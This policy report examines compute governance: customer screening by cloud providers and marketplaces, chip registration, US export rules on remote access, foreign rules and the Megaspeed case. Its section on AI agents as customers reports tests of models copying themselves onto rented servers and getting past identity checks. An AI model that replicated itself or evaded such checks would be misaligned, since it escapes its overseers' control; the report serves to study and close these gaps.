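The objection to screening users of subsidised compute is that it works against the purpose of the subsidy. People who cannot afford commercial prices are also the least able to spend weeks on forms or pay for an outside audit, and a doctoral student with a three-year grant may choose a different project rather than wait. A well-funded developer who fails or avoids the check can buy chips elsewhere, so the conditions would mainly burden people who were never likely to train anything dangerous. Openness also has value because university researchers who can study powerful models may find faults that the companies miss.

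Heim and Anderljung's light conditions for small projects would change almost nothing for most applicants, who already have to describe their work. The objection is more serious for the few academic projects that want a great deal of compute, because a slow review could let competitors overtake them. But the people running the scheme decide how many reviewers to hire and how long reviews can take.

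The Chamber of Commerce proposed adjusting commercial providers' duties to their size, products and risk. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because customers who wanted to avoid attention would go to them. Applying the duties only to providers that can rent more than a set number of linked AI chips to one customer would exempt most small hosts without giving those customers a way to avoid screening.

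### Registering the chips instead

Some researchers who want governments to control dangerous training would start by registering computing clusters. Anyone who owns a large group of linked AI chips would tell the government where it is and what it contains, whether or not they rent it out. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that the largest data centres use too much power and cover too much ground to hide. Officials could therefore check the register against electricity records and satellite images.

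Controlling hardware would fill the biggest gap in customer checks, which is that they miss companies that train models on their own chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) makes the same point about cloud billing records, which are ready to use today but cover only each provider's own business.

The difficulty is deciding which clusters to register. President Biden's order set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations a second, together with very fast networking. At the H100's peak speed of about 10^15, that means 100,000 chips. Yet 32,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, so an owner could have trained a model of that size on a cluster well below the limit. (The order had a separate rule for reporting the training run itself.)

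At the other extreme, Rahman discusses a proposed treaty that would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The London team used 8 to 16 chips, so a threshold that low would cover university laboratories and renew the complaint about burdens on academics. Rahman still finds that a rich developer could avoid registration by spreading the work over many small sites. He would therefore add a limit on the chips' total memory, which restricts how large a model each site can hold.

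Registration depends on owners coming forward. Chip tracking would help catch those who don't, because officials would have a record of who bought each chip and where it should be. They could then ask about chips that had disappeared from the register. Rahman also recommends protecting whistleblowers and tracing suspicious purchases through company accounts.

More ambitious schemes would put the control inside the chip. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security circuits each hold an allowance of operations. The allowance runs down as the chip works, and only a new licence can renew it. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another design, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. H100s already have operation counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and Ansari thinks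 a determined owner could interfere with them.

Hardware controls would take at least five and a half years to put in place, according to an estimate Ansari cites. Development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into service. Chips already sold would remain outside the system. Governments could introduce customer checks much sooner.

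### What each control can see

A register has a gap too, because it may not show who uses the chips. It might list a cloud company's data centre as one cluster with one owner, although hundreds of customers use it. An inspector could confirm that every chip was in place without learning who had rented them last month. Power readings would not settle what the chips were used for, since Ansari points out that a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as AI training.

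Lawmakers can also put the duty on the developer, wherever its chips are. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a California law does it above 10^26. This is the most direct approach because the developer knows what it is training and can test the result. But Ansari notes that regulators rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

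| Who is training the model | Customer check | Cluster registration | Duty on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company using its own registered chips | Misses it, unless the law counts the company's own AI team as a customer | Finds the chips but not the training run | Works if the company reports honestly |
| A well-known company renting a large cluster | Finds it | Finds only the cluster's owner | Works if the company reports honestly |
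| A front company renting a large cluster | Works if the provider discovers the real owner | Finds only the cluster's owner | Probably fails |
| A company hiding its own chips | Misses it | Works only if inspectors or chip records expose the site | Probably fails |

The controls mostly complement each other. A regulator can compare a developer's report with the provider's records if the developer rents computing power, or with the register if it owns its chips. The controls compete mainly for money and political attention, and a government that can adopt only one has to decide whether it worries more about those who rent computing power or those who own chips.

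Amazon's warning about customers moving to their own premises is a good reason not to rely on customer checks alone. Strict rules on renting would make owning chips more attractive to developers who wanted to avoid scrutiny and could afford the hardware. Without a register, the government would not know about them.

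## What the law already requires of compute sellers

No federal law requires American cloud companies to find out which of their customers are training large AI models. Several rules impose similar requirements, but officials wrote them to stop hackers or to keep advanced chips from China, and each covers only some of the customers a safety check would need to cover. The most demanding of them took effect on 19 November 2026.

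### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

Export controls apply when goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country. A company in Shanghai that rents a chip in Singapore receives only the results of the chip's calculations. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, advised that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. BIS also considered that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use a program on an American server, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

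These opinions began to matter much more in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions also applied to Chinese companies abroad. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy a rack of H100s without a licence, but it could rent one from a Malaysian data centre.

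BIS had already tried to narrow the gap in a policy statement of May 2025. It warned that a chip seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese customer, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That test at least concerned what the customer was training, but a chip seller would seldom know so much about a cloud company's customers.

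### The 2021 order and the unfinished rule

President Trump's order on cloud customers, signed on his last full day in office in January 2021, used emergency powers instead of export law, so it could cover services as well as shipments. It called for identity checks on foreign customers and let the Commerce Department forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreign customers or for customers in a particular country. President Biden's order of October 2023 added the requirement to report AI training.

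Commerce combined the two in its January 2024 proposal. Each American provider would have had to write a customer identification programme, a set of procedures for determining which customers were foreign and verifying who they and their beneficial owners were. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed programmes too, and providers would have had to certify to Commerce every year that their own were up to date.

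A separate reporting duty would have given a provider 15 days to tell Commerce once it knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help hackers. Officials planned to define such models later. In the meantime, Biden's order covered models whose training run took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. The cluster requirement would have excluded many runs from reporting, since a customer could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days with about a third of the chips needed to meet it.

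The public could comment until the end of April 2024, and the industry objected to the cost, the ease of evasion and the loss of privacy. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction to require the AI reports but left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finish the rule on identity checks.

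Sanctions law forbids American cloud companies from serving people and organisations on the Treasury's lists. This gives them a reason to check customers' names against those lists, but not to ask what an unlisted customer is training.

### A customer check attached to a chip licence

In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on selling certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. Officials now judge licence applications case by case instead of presuming they should refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attached conditions, most of which protect American buyers. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount sold for use in the United States.

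One condition in the Federal Register text requires the company that finally receives the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to stop unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The text gives as examples parties already subject to US export restrictions, such as companies on the government's trade blacklist.

This condition does require compute providers to screen their users, but the providers will normally be in China, where American inspectors have little freedom to check whether they do. It also binds only companies that want these particular chips, and a customer who is on no American list can train whatever it likes.

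### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals directly with rented chips. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before officials considered public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS has to administer it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

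The rule controls the delivery of a chip to the data centre. Renting out the chip is still not an export in itself. Wiley concludes that the 2009 opinion still applies but covers much less than it did.

A distributor shipping AI servers to a data centre in Japan, for example, needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo). The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered there. The distributor also needs a licence if the computing power will reach the customer indirectly, such as through a reseller. BIS decides each application on its merits.

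In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts, so a distributor cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS also requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers, even through other companies.

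The ownership search is wider than the licensing test. A data centre serving a Singaporean company has to identify a Chinese shareholder with a 30% stake, but may then find that no licence is needed because the company's headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore.

The duty continues after delivery. A data centre might buy its chips for local customers and take on a large Chinese customer two years later. Morrison Foerster explains that this change of use can itself require a licence, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, because it lacks the exemption, common in export rules, for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

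Data centres already serving these customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips is a serious threat to operators that plan to expand, but less so to those that already have all the chips they want. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies are contestable.

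A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere. American companies are exempt if the seller's shipments to them are reported regularly (monthly, according to Stan). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they buy.

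### What counts towards the limit

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that US export controls have used for AI chips since October 2023. The formula for one chip is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits in each number).

The formula includes a 2 because each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and the last term, the length of the numbers in bits, largely cancels out that difference. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 16,000. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

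The limit is therefore equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

If a customer kept 750 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation, it would get

750 × 8,760 hours × 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour ≈ 9.2 × 10^24 operations,

or just under 10^25. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, the year would cost about $18 million. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them are enough, but they would do roughly the same amount of 16-bit work in a year as the 750 H100s. A customer who trained with 8-bit numbers could get up to twice as many operations from either group.

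The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. On 750 chips, that would take about five months, and a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The limit therefore covers any customer renting a cluster for the largest training runs, but a customer willing to wait could train a substantial model without reaching it.

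TPP measures the capacity of the chips but not how long a customer uses them, whereas Egan and Heim's running total rises with every hour of use. A customer who rented 700 H100s for three years would stay below the BIS limit throughout, but the running total would pass 10^25 operations after about 14 months.

According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to the capacity of a single data centre or the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two linked sites. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

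One customer's rentals from unrelated operators do not appear to be counted together. If two unconnected companies each rented 700 H100s to the same Chinese developer, each would count 700, although the developer had 1,400. The rentals might be counted together if the developer joined the two groups of chips over the internet to train one model, because digital links can make data centres "linked". But neither operator would necessarily know about the other.

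It is also unclear whether a data centre must add together the computing power it provides to several small Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". A data centre with ten such customers, each renting 100 H100s, would exceed the limit only on the second reading. The firm recommends that the industry address both the limit and the method of adding up in its comments.

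### A test of headquarters

Whether the November rule requires a licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on what it trains. A data centre in Japan therefore needs a licence to let a Shanghai company forecast the weather on 800 H100s, but not to let a Californian company train an untested model on 80,000.

The two aims overlap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the rule partly by citing the use of advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation, which all worry people concerned with safety too. However, BIS looks for these dangers in foreign governments and the companies within their reach.

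The customer's workload matters only if it is a commercial recommender system, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose which products or posts to show people. Companies may still rent chips for this purpose without a licence. A data centre that relies on this exemption will need a way to tell a recommender system from a language model, which is a small version of the workload verification that a safety scheme would require.

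The rule does not seem to cover chips inside the United States. It requires a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and moving a server from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have covered a Chinese company that rented the server in Virginia. For now, American law regulates that company's rentals in Japan more closely than its rentals in the United States.

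### India, China and the European Union

Other governments have gone further than the United States in making cloud companies identify customers, though not for AI safety. The table compares their rules with the November rule and with the EU's AI Act, which puts its duties on developers.

| Law | Who has the duty | Who or what it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's cybersecurity directions, 2022 | Cloud companies, data centres, and sellers of virtual servers and private networks | Every customer | Validate names and contact details; record ownership and purpose |
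| China's real-name rules | Internet and telecoms companies | Users who sign up for a service | Obtain the user's real identity before supplying the service |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission; assess and reduce serious risks |
| US rule of November 2026 | Exporters and overseas data centres | Companies based in listed countries, above 12,000,000 TPP | Investigate ownership and obtain a licence |

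India's directions resemble Egan and Heim's scheme most closely. CERT-In, the government agency that handles cyber incidents, issued them in April 2022 so that investigators could trace attacks. Providers must keep records, including the dates of hire and the internet addresses the customer used, for at least five years after the customer leaves. They must validate the customer's name, address and telephone number, but need only record the customer's purpose for hiring the service. A developer could write "research" and satisfy the rule. No amount of computing power triggers a report, so the government would probably look at the records only after something had gone wrong.

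The directions also offer some evidence on whether checks drive business abroad. Several companies that sell virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and activity, removed their servers from India to avoid keeping records on their customers. But privacy is their whole product and their servers are cheap to replace, while an AI data centre would be far harder to move.

China requires users to give their real identity before they can use many internet services, and the large cloud companies verify it when a customer opens an account. The authorities want to be able to connect online activity to a person, which is the use of identity records that civil-liberties groups fear. The Chinese rules show that a government can impose checks on a very large number of customers if it cares little about their objections. But the rules concern the account holder and not the size of the job,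 so they are not evidence that the checks reveal dangerous training.

EU law places no general duty on cloud companies to identify the people who rent AI chips. The Digital Services Act does require some online marketplaces to verify the traders who sell through them. A compute marketplace that dealt with consumers would therefore have to check who owns the chips, but a safety regulator would want to know who rents them. The act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what customers store or transmit. Limited checks on very large customers might be compatible with that ban, but continuously inspecting every customer's work would be hard to defend.

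### Bills that would go further

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that included a customer check designed for safety. The check would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's training promptly.

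The check applied to American and foreign customers alike. Like Biden's order, it exempted many clusters large enough for a covered training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. The law California adopted a year later puts duties on developers but does not require cluster operators to check their customers.

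The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote use of a chip much as it controls exports. Like the November rule, it is aimed at access by foreign adversaries.

Three broader proposals on advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These main provisions apply to companies that build models, but a regulator with such powers would find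 cloud companies' records useful, if only for finding developers that had not come forward.

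## What cloud providers and compute marketplaces check today

No American law requires sellers to screen customers for dangerous AI training, so most check only what their own business needs. They want to be paid, keep fraudsters and spammers off their machines, and avoid serving anyone on a sanctions list.

### Opening an account

Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud ask a new customer for contact details, a working phone number and a payment card. That is enough to rent an ordinary server but usually not the best AI chips, because a new account starts with a low quota for them, often zero, and the customer has to request more. The companies use quotas to ration scarce chips and limit their losses from stolen cards, but a quota request also gives staff a chance to ask what the chips are for. A customer who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract anyway.

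Smaller cloud providers rely heavily on payment methods to identify customers. Vultr, an independent cloud company, says in its help page *Why do I need to enter a payment method* that a valid payment method verifies the customer's identity and protects against fraud and spam. DigitalOcean's *Payment Methods* gives much the same reason. In effect, these companies rely on the customer's bank, which had to identify the cardholder before issuing a card. But the bank does not share its records with the cloud company, which therefore learns little about who owns the customer's business or who will use the account.

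Less mainstream sellers often ask customers for less information. The table compares seven of them, using details from the two help pages above, Runpod's *Billing overview*, San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025), Clore.ai's *FAQ* and Akash Network's *Billing & Credits*.

| Seller | Type | What a new customer provides | Ways to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vultr | Independent cloud | A valid payment method | Cards, PayPal, Alipay, cryptocurrency |
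| DigitalOcean | Independent cloud | A valid payment method | Cards (but not prepaid or virtual ones), PayPal; cryptocurrency for some customers |
| Runpod | Specialist AI cloud | A payment method, plus any identity check required for cryptocurrency | Cards, cryptocurrency; invoices above $5,000 |
| San Francisco Compute | Marketplace | An application, followed by the company's onboarding process | Money paid in advance, or a card |
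| Vast.ai | Marketplace | A verified email address | Cards, cryptocurrency |
| Clore.ai | Marketplace | A verified email address | Cryptocurrency |
| Akash | Blockchain network | A cryptocurrency wallet, or a verified email address | Cryptocurrency, cards, bank transfer, Amazon Pay, Cash App |

Customers who pay in cryptocurrency may still have to identify themselves to the payment processor, depending on the processor and the amount. The seller may never see the result of that identity check.

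Runpod also limits how fast a new customer can spend, to $80 an hour. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip per hour, that would pay for 29 H100s, which could perform nearly 9 × 10^22 operations in 90 days. Reaching 10^25 operations in the same time would take 3,200 chips and about $8,800 an hour, 110 times the limit. Runpod set the limit to protect customers from runaway bills, and it rises automatically as an account builds up a history. A customer who wants a higher limit sooner has to contact support and describe the planned use. Runpod could add a safety check to that conversation at little extra cost, provided the automatic increases stopped at some point.

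### What the terms forbid, and who enforces them

San Francisco Compute's customers may not use its marketplace for anything unlawful, fraudulent, offensive or obscene. They must also promise that neither they nor their owners are on US sanctions or trade blacklists or based in places such as Iran, North Korea or Russia. The terms do not name China, so a Chinese company that is on none of the lists could honestly make this promise. The terms do not mention any documents to support the promise, and San Francisco Compute does not guarantee a customer's identity to other users. Its onboarding process may involve more than the terms describe.

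The largest cloud providers have similar bans on crime, hacking and spam. Microsoft and Google also forbid customers to mine cryptocurrency without permission, and San Francisco Compute bans mining altogether. Miners have a long record of running up bills on stolen cards and free credits, so cloud providers have a commercial reason to look for them. They have no such reason to look for dangerous training, because a reckless developer who pays on time can still be a profitable customer. Their general terms do not limit the size of a training run or require the developer to test the model.

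The seller decides whether to enforce its terms. San Francisco Compute reserves the right to monitor customers' activity and data for compliance and can suspend an account immediately, but it has not promised to monitor anyone.

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of the Israeli military after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft had always known that its customer was Israel's defence ministry. It found support for the report in its own business records, without opening the customer's files, but it carried out that review only after the report was published. A compute provider that knew exactly who was training a model could likewise miss a danger unless it had a duty to look for one.

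### Why marketplaces know less about their customers

Vast.ai carries out checks similar to a bank's on the people who supply the chips. According to Vast.ai's *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, the company audits the data centres in its "secure cloud" and documents their ownership, identity and source of funds. A renter, by contrast, needs only a verified email address and $5 of credit, which buys less than two hours on an H100.

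The imbalance makes commercial sense because a renter sends valuable data to a stranger's computer and wants to know that the stranger is trustworthy. Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* warns that individual owners may have less formal security than data centres. In *Vast.ai*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel still wanted more information about suppliers, since renters can generally see only where a machine is. The supplier takes less risk because it is paid through the platform and the renter's software runs in a container, which keeps it separate from other work on the machine.

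Compute marketplaces are better placed to identify renters than the machines' owners are, because the marketplaces hold the renters' accounts. A law that put this duty on the owners would make hundreds of small businesses investigate people they never deal with. At least one marketplace already checks its users. Solidus AI Tech's *Compute Marketplace Terms and Conditions* require them to pass an identity check, a business check or both before they can use the service. This shows that a marketplace can operate with checks, although its customers could easily go to a competitor that has none.

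The problem gets worse when one marketplace sells through another. Akash Network announced that Prime Intellect, another seller of computing power, had added Akash's chips to its platform. The owner of an Akash machine may then be two companies away from the user, and each company may assume that the other has checked the user.

Akash poses a further difficulty because it is a network rather than a conventional company. Owners offer their machines, renters choose among the offers, and a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers) records the deals and payments. Horn describes access as "permissionless" in *Introducing: Credit Card Payments in Akash Console*. Before Akash accepted cards, renters had to pay from cryptocurrency wallets they controlled themselves, so not even a card company had identified them.

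The operator of Akash's website could check everyone who signs up there, but some renters would then deal with the network directly from their crypto wallets. A government could require the machine owners to check renters, since owners can refuse or stop a job, but it would have to find them first, and they may live in many countries. Akash also lets one party pay for another's computing without controlling what the other party runs. This is useful for grants and student competitions, but even a successful check on the payer might not identify the user.

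These gaps matter less for the largest training runs than for smaller ones. A developer who needs 3,200 closely linked chips cannot get them from hobbyists' machines. Marketplaces are a more realistic source for someone who wants to fine-tune an existing model for a harmful purpose or run copies of a stolen one. Screening rules with a high compute threshold would exempt those customers anyway.

### When a buyer can resell chip time

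San Francisco Compute sells chip time in advance. Each offer states the price, start time, rental length, number and type of machines, and region. A buyer places an order, and the marketplace holds the money until it finds a match. The buyer gets access to the machines at the start time.

A buyer can resell unused time with the company's permission. Otherwise, the terms forbid customers from reselling the service or letting third parties use it. One clause suggests that a buyer can resell time only once the machines are running, which would prevent a contract from being resold several times before delivery. Other marketplaces could allow such trading, which raises the question of when a check would be most useful.

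Suppose a data centre lists 400 machines with eight H100s each, available for 90 days from 1 September. That is enough for a training run of 10^25 operations. At that point the marketplace can verify that the chips exist and who owns them, but nobody knows who will use them. In June a trading firm buys the contract, expecting the price to rise. A thorough check on the firm would find a respectable business with no plans to train a model. In August the firm sells the contract to an AI developer, whose staff log in on 1 September.

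The check before delivery is the essential one, because nobody can train a model without access to the machines. But if the marketplace asked no questions until then, a developer might fail the check on the day its project was due to start, leaving the chips idle. It would be sensible to identify every trader when it opens an account and, a few weeks before a large order is delivered, to investigate who owns the recipient and what it plans to use the chips for. The rules would also have to say who bears the loss if the buyer fails the check.

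Under Nvidia's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, customers of its matching service register with a business email address and ask to reserve chips from one or more providers. A provider cannot see the customer's name until it formally accepts the request, so it cannot screen the customer before then. It must also agree not to try to find out who the customer is. Nvidia wants providers and customers to choose each other on technical grounds rather than through existing relationships.

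The provider can still investigate between accepting the request and signing a contract. But if a customer has approached several providers, the first to sign gets the business, so one that spent a month tracing the customer's owners would probably lose to one that skipped this check. A legal duty on all providers to investigate would remove the advantage of skipping it, which is a good argument against leaving the checks voluntary.

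CME's planned futures need no such check because they settle in cash. Each contract represents 730 chip-hours, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*. A company that bought 100 contracts at $2.74 an hour would gain about $55,000 if the index rose to $3.50. A developer planning a run of 10^25 operations could hedge against higher prices with about 9,600 contracts, but it would still have to rent the chips.

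### Chinese customers in South-East Asia

Until the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips legally in South-East Asia, so a Malaysian data centre had little reason to refuse a Chinese customer or hide the customer's name. The companies that made the chips and built the servers knew much less about who used them.

Server makers may not know who finally uses their servers. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Super Micro about this, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reported that the investigation began after an anonymous tip. This lends some support to Egan and Heim's proposal to reward people who report violations. Fortune also described an earlier report that Nvidia had asked the two server makers to audit customers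 in South-East Asia. The audits were meant to confirm that the customers still had the servers, and would not have revealed who was renting them.

The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose purchases of billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips raised suspicions in Washington. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). That left Nvidia little time to investigate the company before approving it.

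Megaspeed's paperwork would have passed a simple identity check. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) describes company records showing that Megaspeed is wholly owned by another Singapore company, Swiftdata, and that the same two Singaporeans are the only listed officers of both. Its accounts, however, show no revenue in 2023 and a rise in assets from $33 million that year to $3 billion in 2024. Thairath Online, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reported that Megaspeed had imported equipment worth thousands of times its available cash without explaining who paid for it. US officials were investigating its ownership. Megaspeed denied all the allegations.

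A seller that asked where Megaspeed's money came from would have had good reason to stop and investigate. Vast.ai already asks its data centres where their money comes from.

The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products to the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, which is itself a compute provider. Most of the products came from the American branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions for supplying technology to China's military. Megaspeed put the chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China over the internet. The newspaper noted that this was not necessarily illegal. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

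In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's checks on Megaspeed, saying in an interview that it had studied where Megaspeed used its chips and "counted every one" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026). Even if the count was accurate, it would show only that the chips were still in the right buildings, and a Chinese developer could have been using all of them remotely from Shanghai.

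Later reports cast doubt on Nvidia's control over the hardware as well. Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing the chips. Both could be true if Megaspeed used other sellers, but then Nvidia's decision achieved little. At the end of November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that is one of Nvidia's most powerful products, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Huang's link to the building does not prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

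The Megaspeed case suggests that screening can be difficult even with a high threshold. The company was one of the most conspicuous chip buyers in Asia, and more than three years after its relaunch, investigators were still trying to establish who was behind it. But the law did not yet require anyone to identify the people renting its chips, so the case is stronger evidence that voluntary checks fail than that compulsory ones would fail.

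Everyone involved was also concerned with export controls rather than AI safety. Even if Nvidia had identified every Chinese company that used Megaspeed's data centres, it would not have known whether any of them was training a dangerous model.

### AI agents as customers

Egan and Heim hoped that identity checks would stop an AI agent from renting computers for copies of itself. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, which tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself onto rented computers. These skills include obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's parameters, and keeping the copy running. In the tests, the best models of early 2025 could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass know-your-customer checks.

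The gap was narrowing by the end of that year. In a December 2025 review of AI trends, the institute reported that two models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, which included simplified identity checks. It doubted that they could complete all the necessary steps in the real world without being noticed. Models have become much more capable since then, so their difficulties in 2025 are a poor guide to how well the checks would work now.

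An agent may be able to rent computing power without deceiving anybody, by finding a seller that accepts cryptocurrency and asks only for an email address. Some sellers welcome automated customers. According to a document from the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, Akash's voters approved a framework in early 2025 that lets software agents obtain computing power without human intervention. Stricter checks at Amazon or Microsoft would not stop an agent that could rent chips through Akash instead.

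## What public compute schemes check today

An AI agent that can rent chips through Akash would find it much harder to get computing time from a public scheme. Governments give chip time to people who have an employer and a written plan, and they have so many applicants that reviewers must read the plans to choose among them. But the reviewers judge scientific merit and economic promise, and few are required to consider whether the finished model could do harm.

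The table compares three schemes that have detailed public rules. The third, the AI Factories, is a network of supercomputing centres under EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body.

| | UK AI Research Resource | US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | EuroHPC AI Factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers and developers at UK universities, companies and public bodies | Researchers and teachers at US institutions; small companies with federal grants | Mainly small companies in the EU and associated countries, with a separate route for scientists |
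| Proof of identity | Work email address, employment contract | Work email address, list of the whole team | Eligibility check on a short application |
| Check on company ownership | Company number on the small-business route; due diligence on start-ups | Mostly left to the agency that gave the company its grant | The company must be based in an eligible country |
| Question about misuse | An ethics question on the largest call | None among the review criteria | None in the quickest route's assessment |
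| After the award | Usage quotas on large projects; the operator can halt jobs and close accounts | Progress reports, a final report and a public list of projects | Final report |

### An employer vouches for the applicant

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, gives newcomers 10,000 chip-hours through its Gateway route. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, every team member needs a work email address that shows their name, and UKRI may reject an application that includes a Gmail address. The project lead must have an employment contract that lasts longer than the project.

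The American rules are similar. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) tell applicants that every user must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, though most of the machines are open to foreign citizens. The proposal must name every team member, including students.

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, the largest machine in the British scheme. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, each user has a personal ID for each project and normally logs in through their own university's system. Bristol therefore relies on each university to know its own staff and students, much as Vultr relies on a customer's bank, but a university is the better judge because it has usually met the person.

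This works less well for a new company, whose founder can issue both the email address and the employment contract. UKRI says its route for small businesses requires a registration number from Companies House, the UK company register. The register names anyone who holds more than 25% of a company, and in November 2025 Companies House began requiring directors and owners to verify their identity. UKRI could look up a beneficial owner in minutes, but its reviewers do not score ownership.

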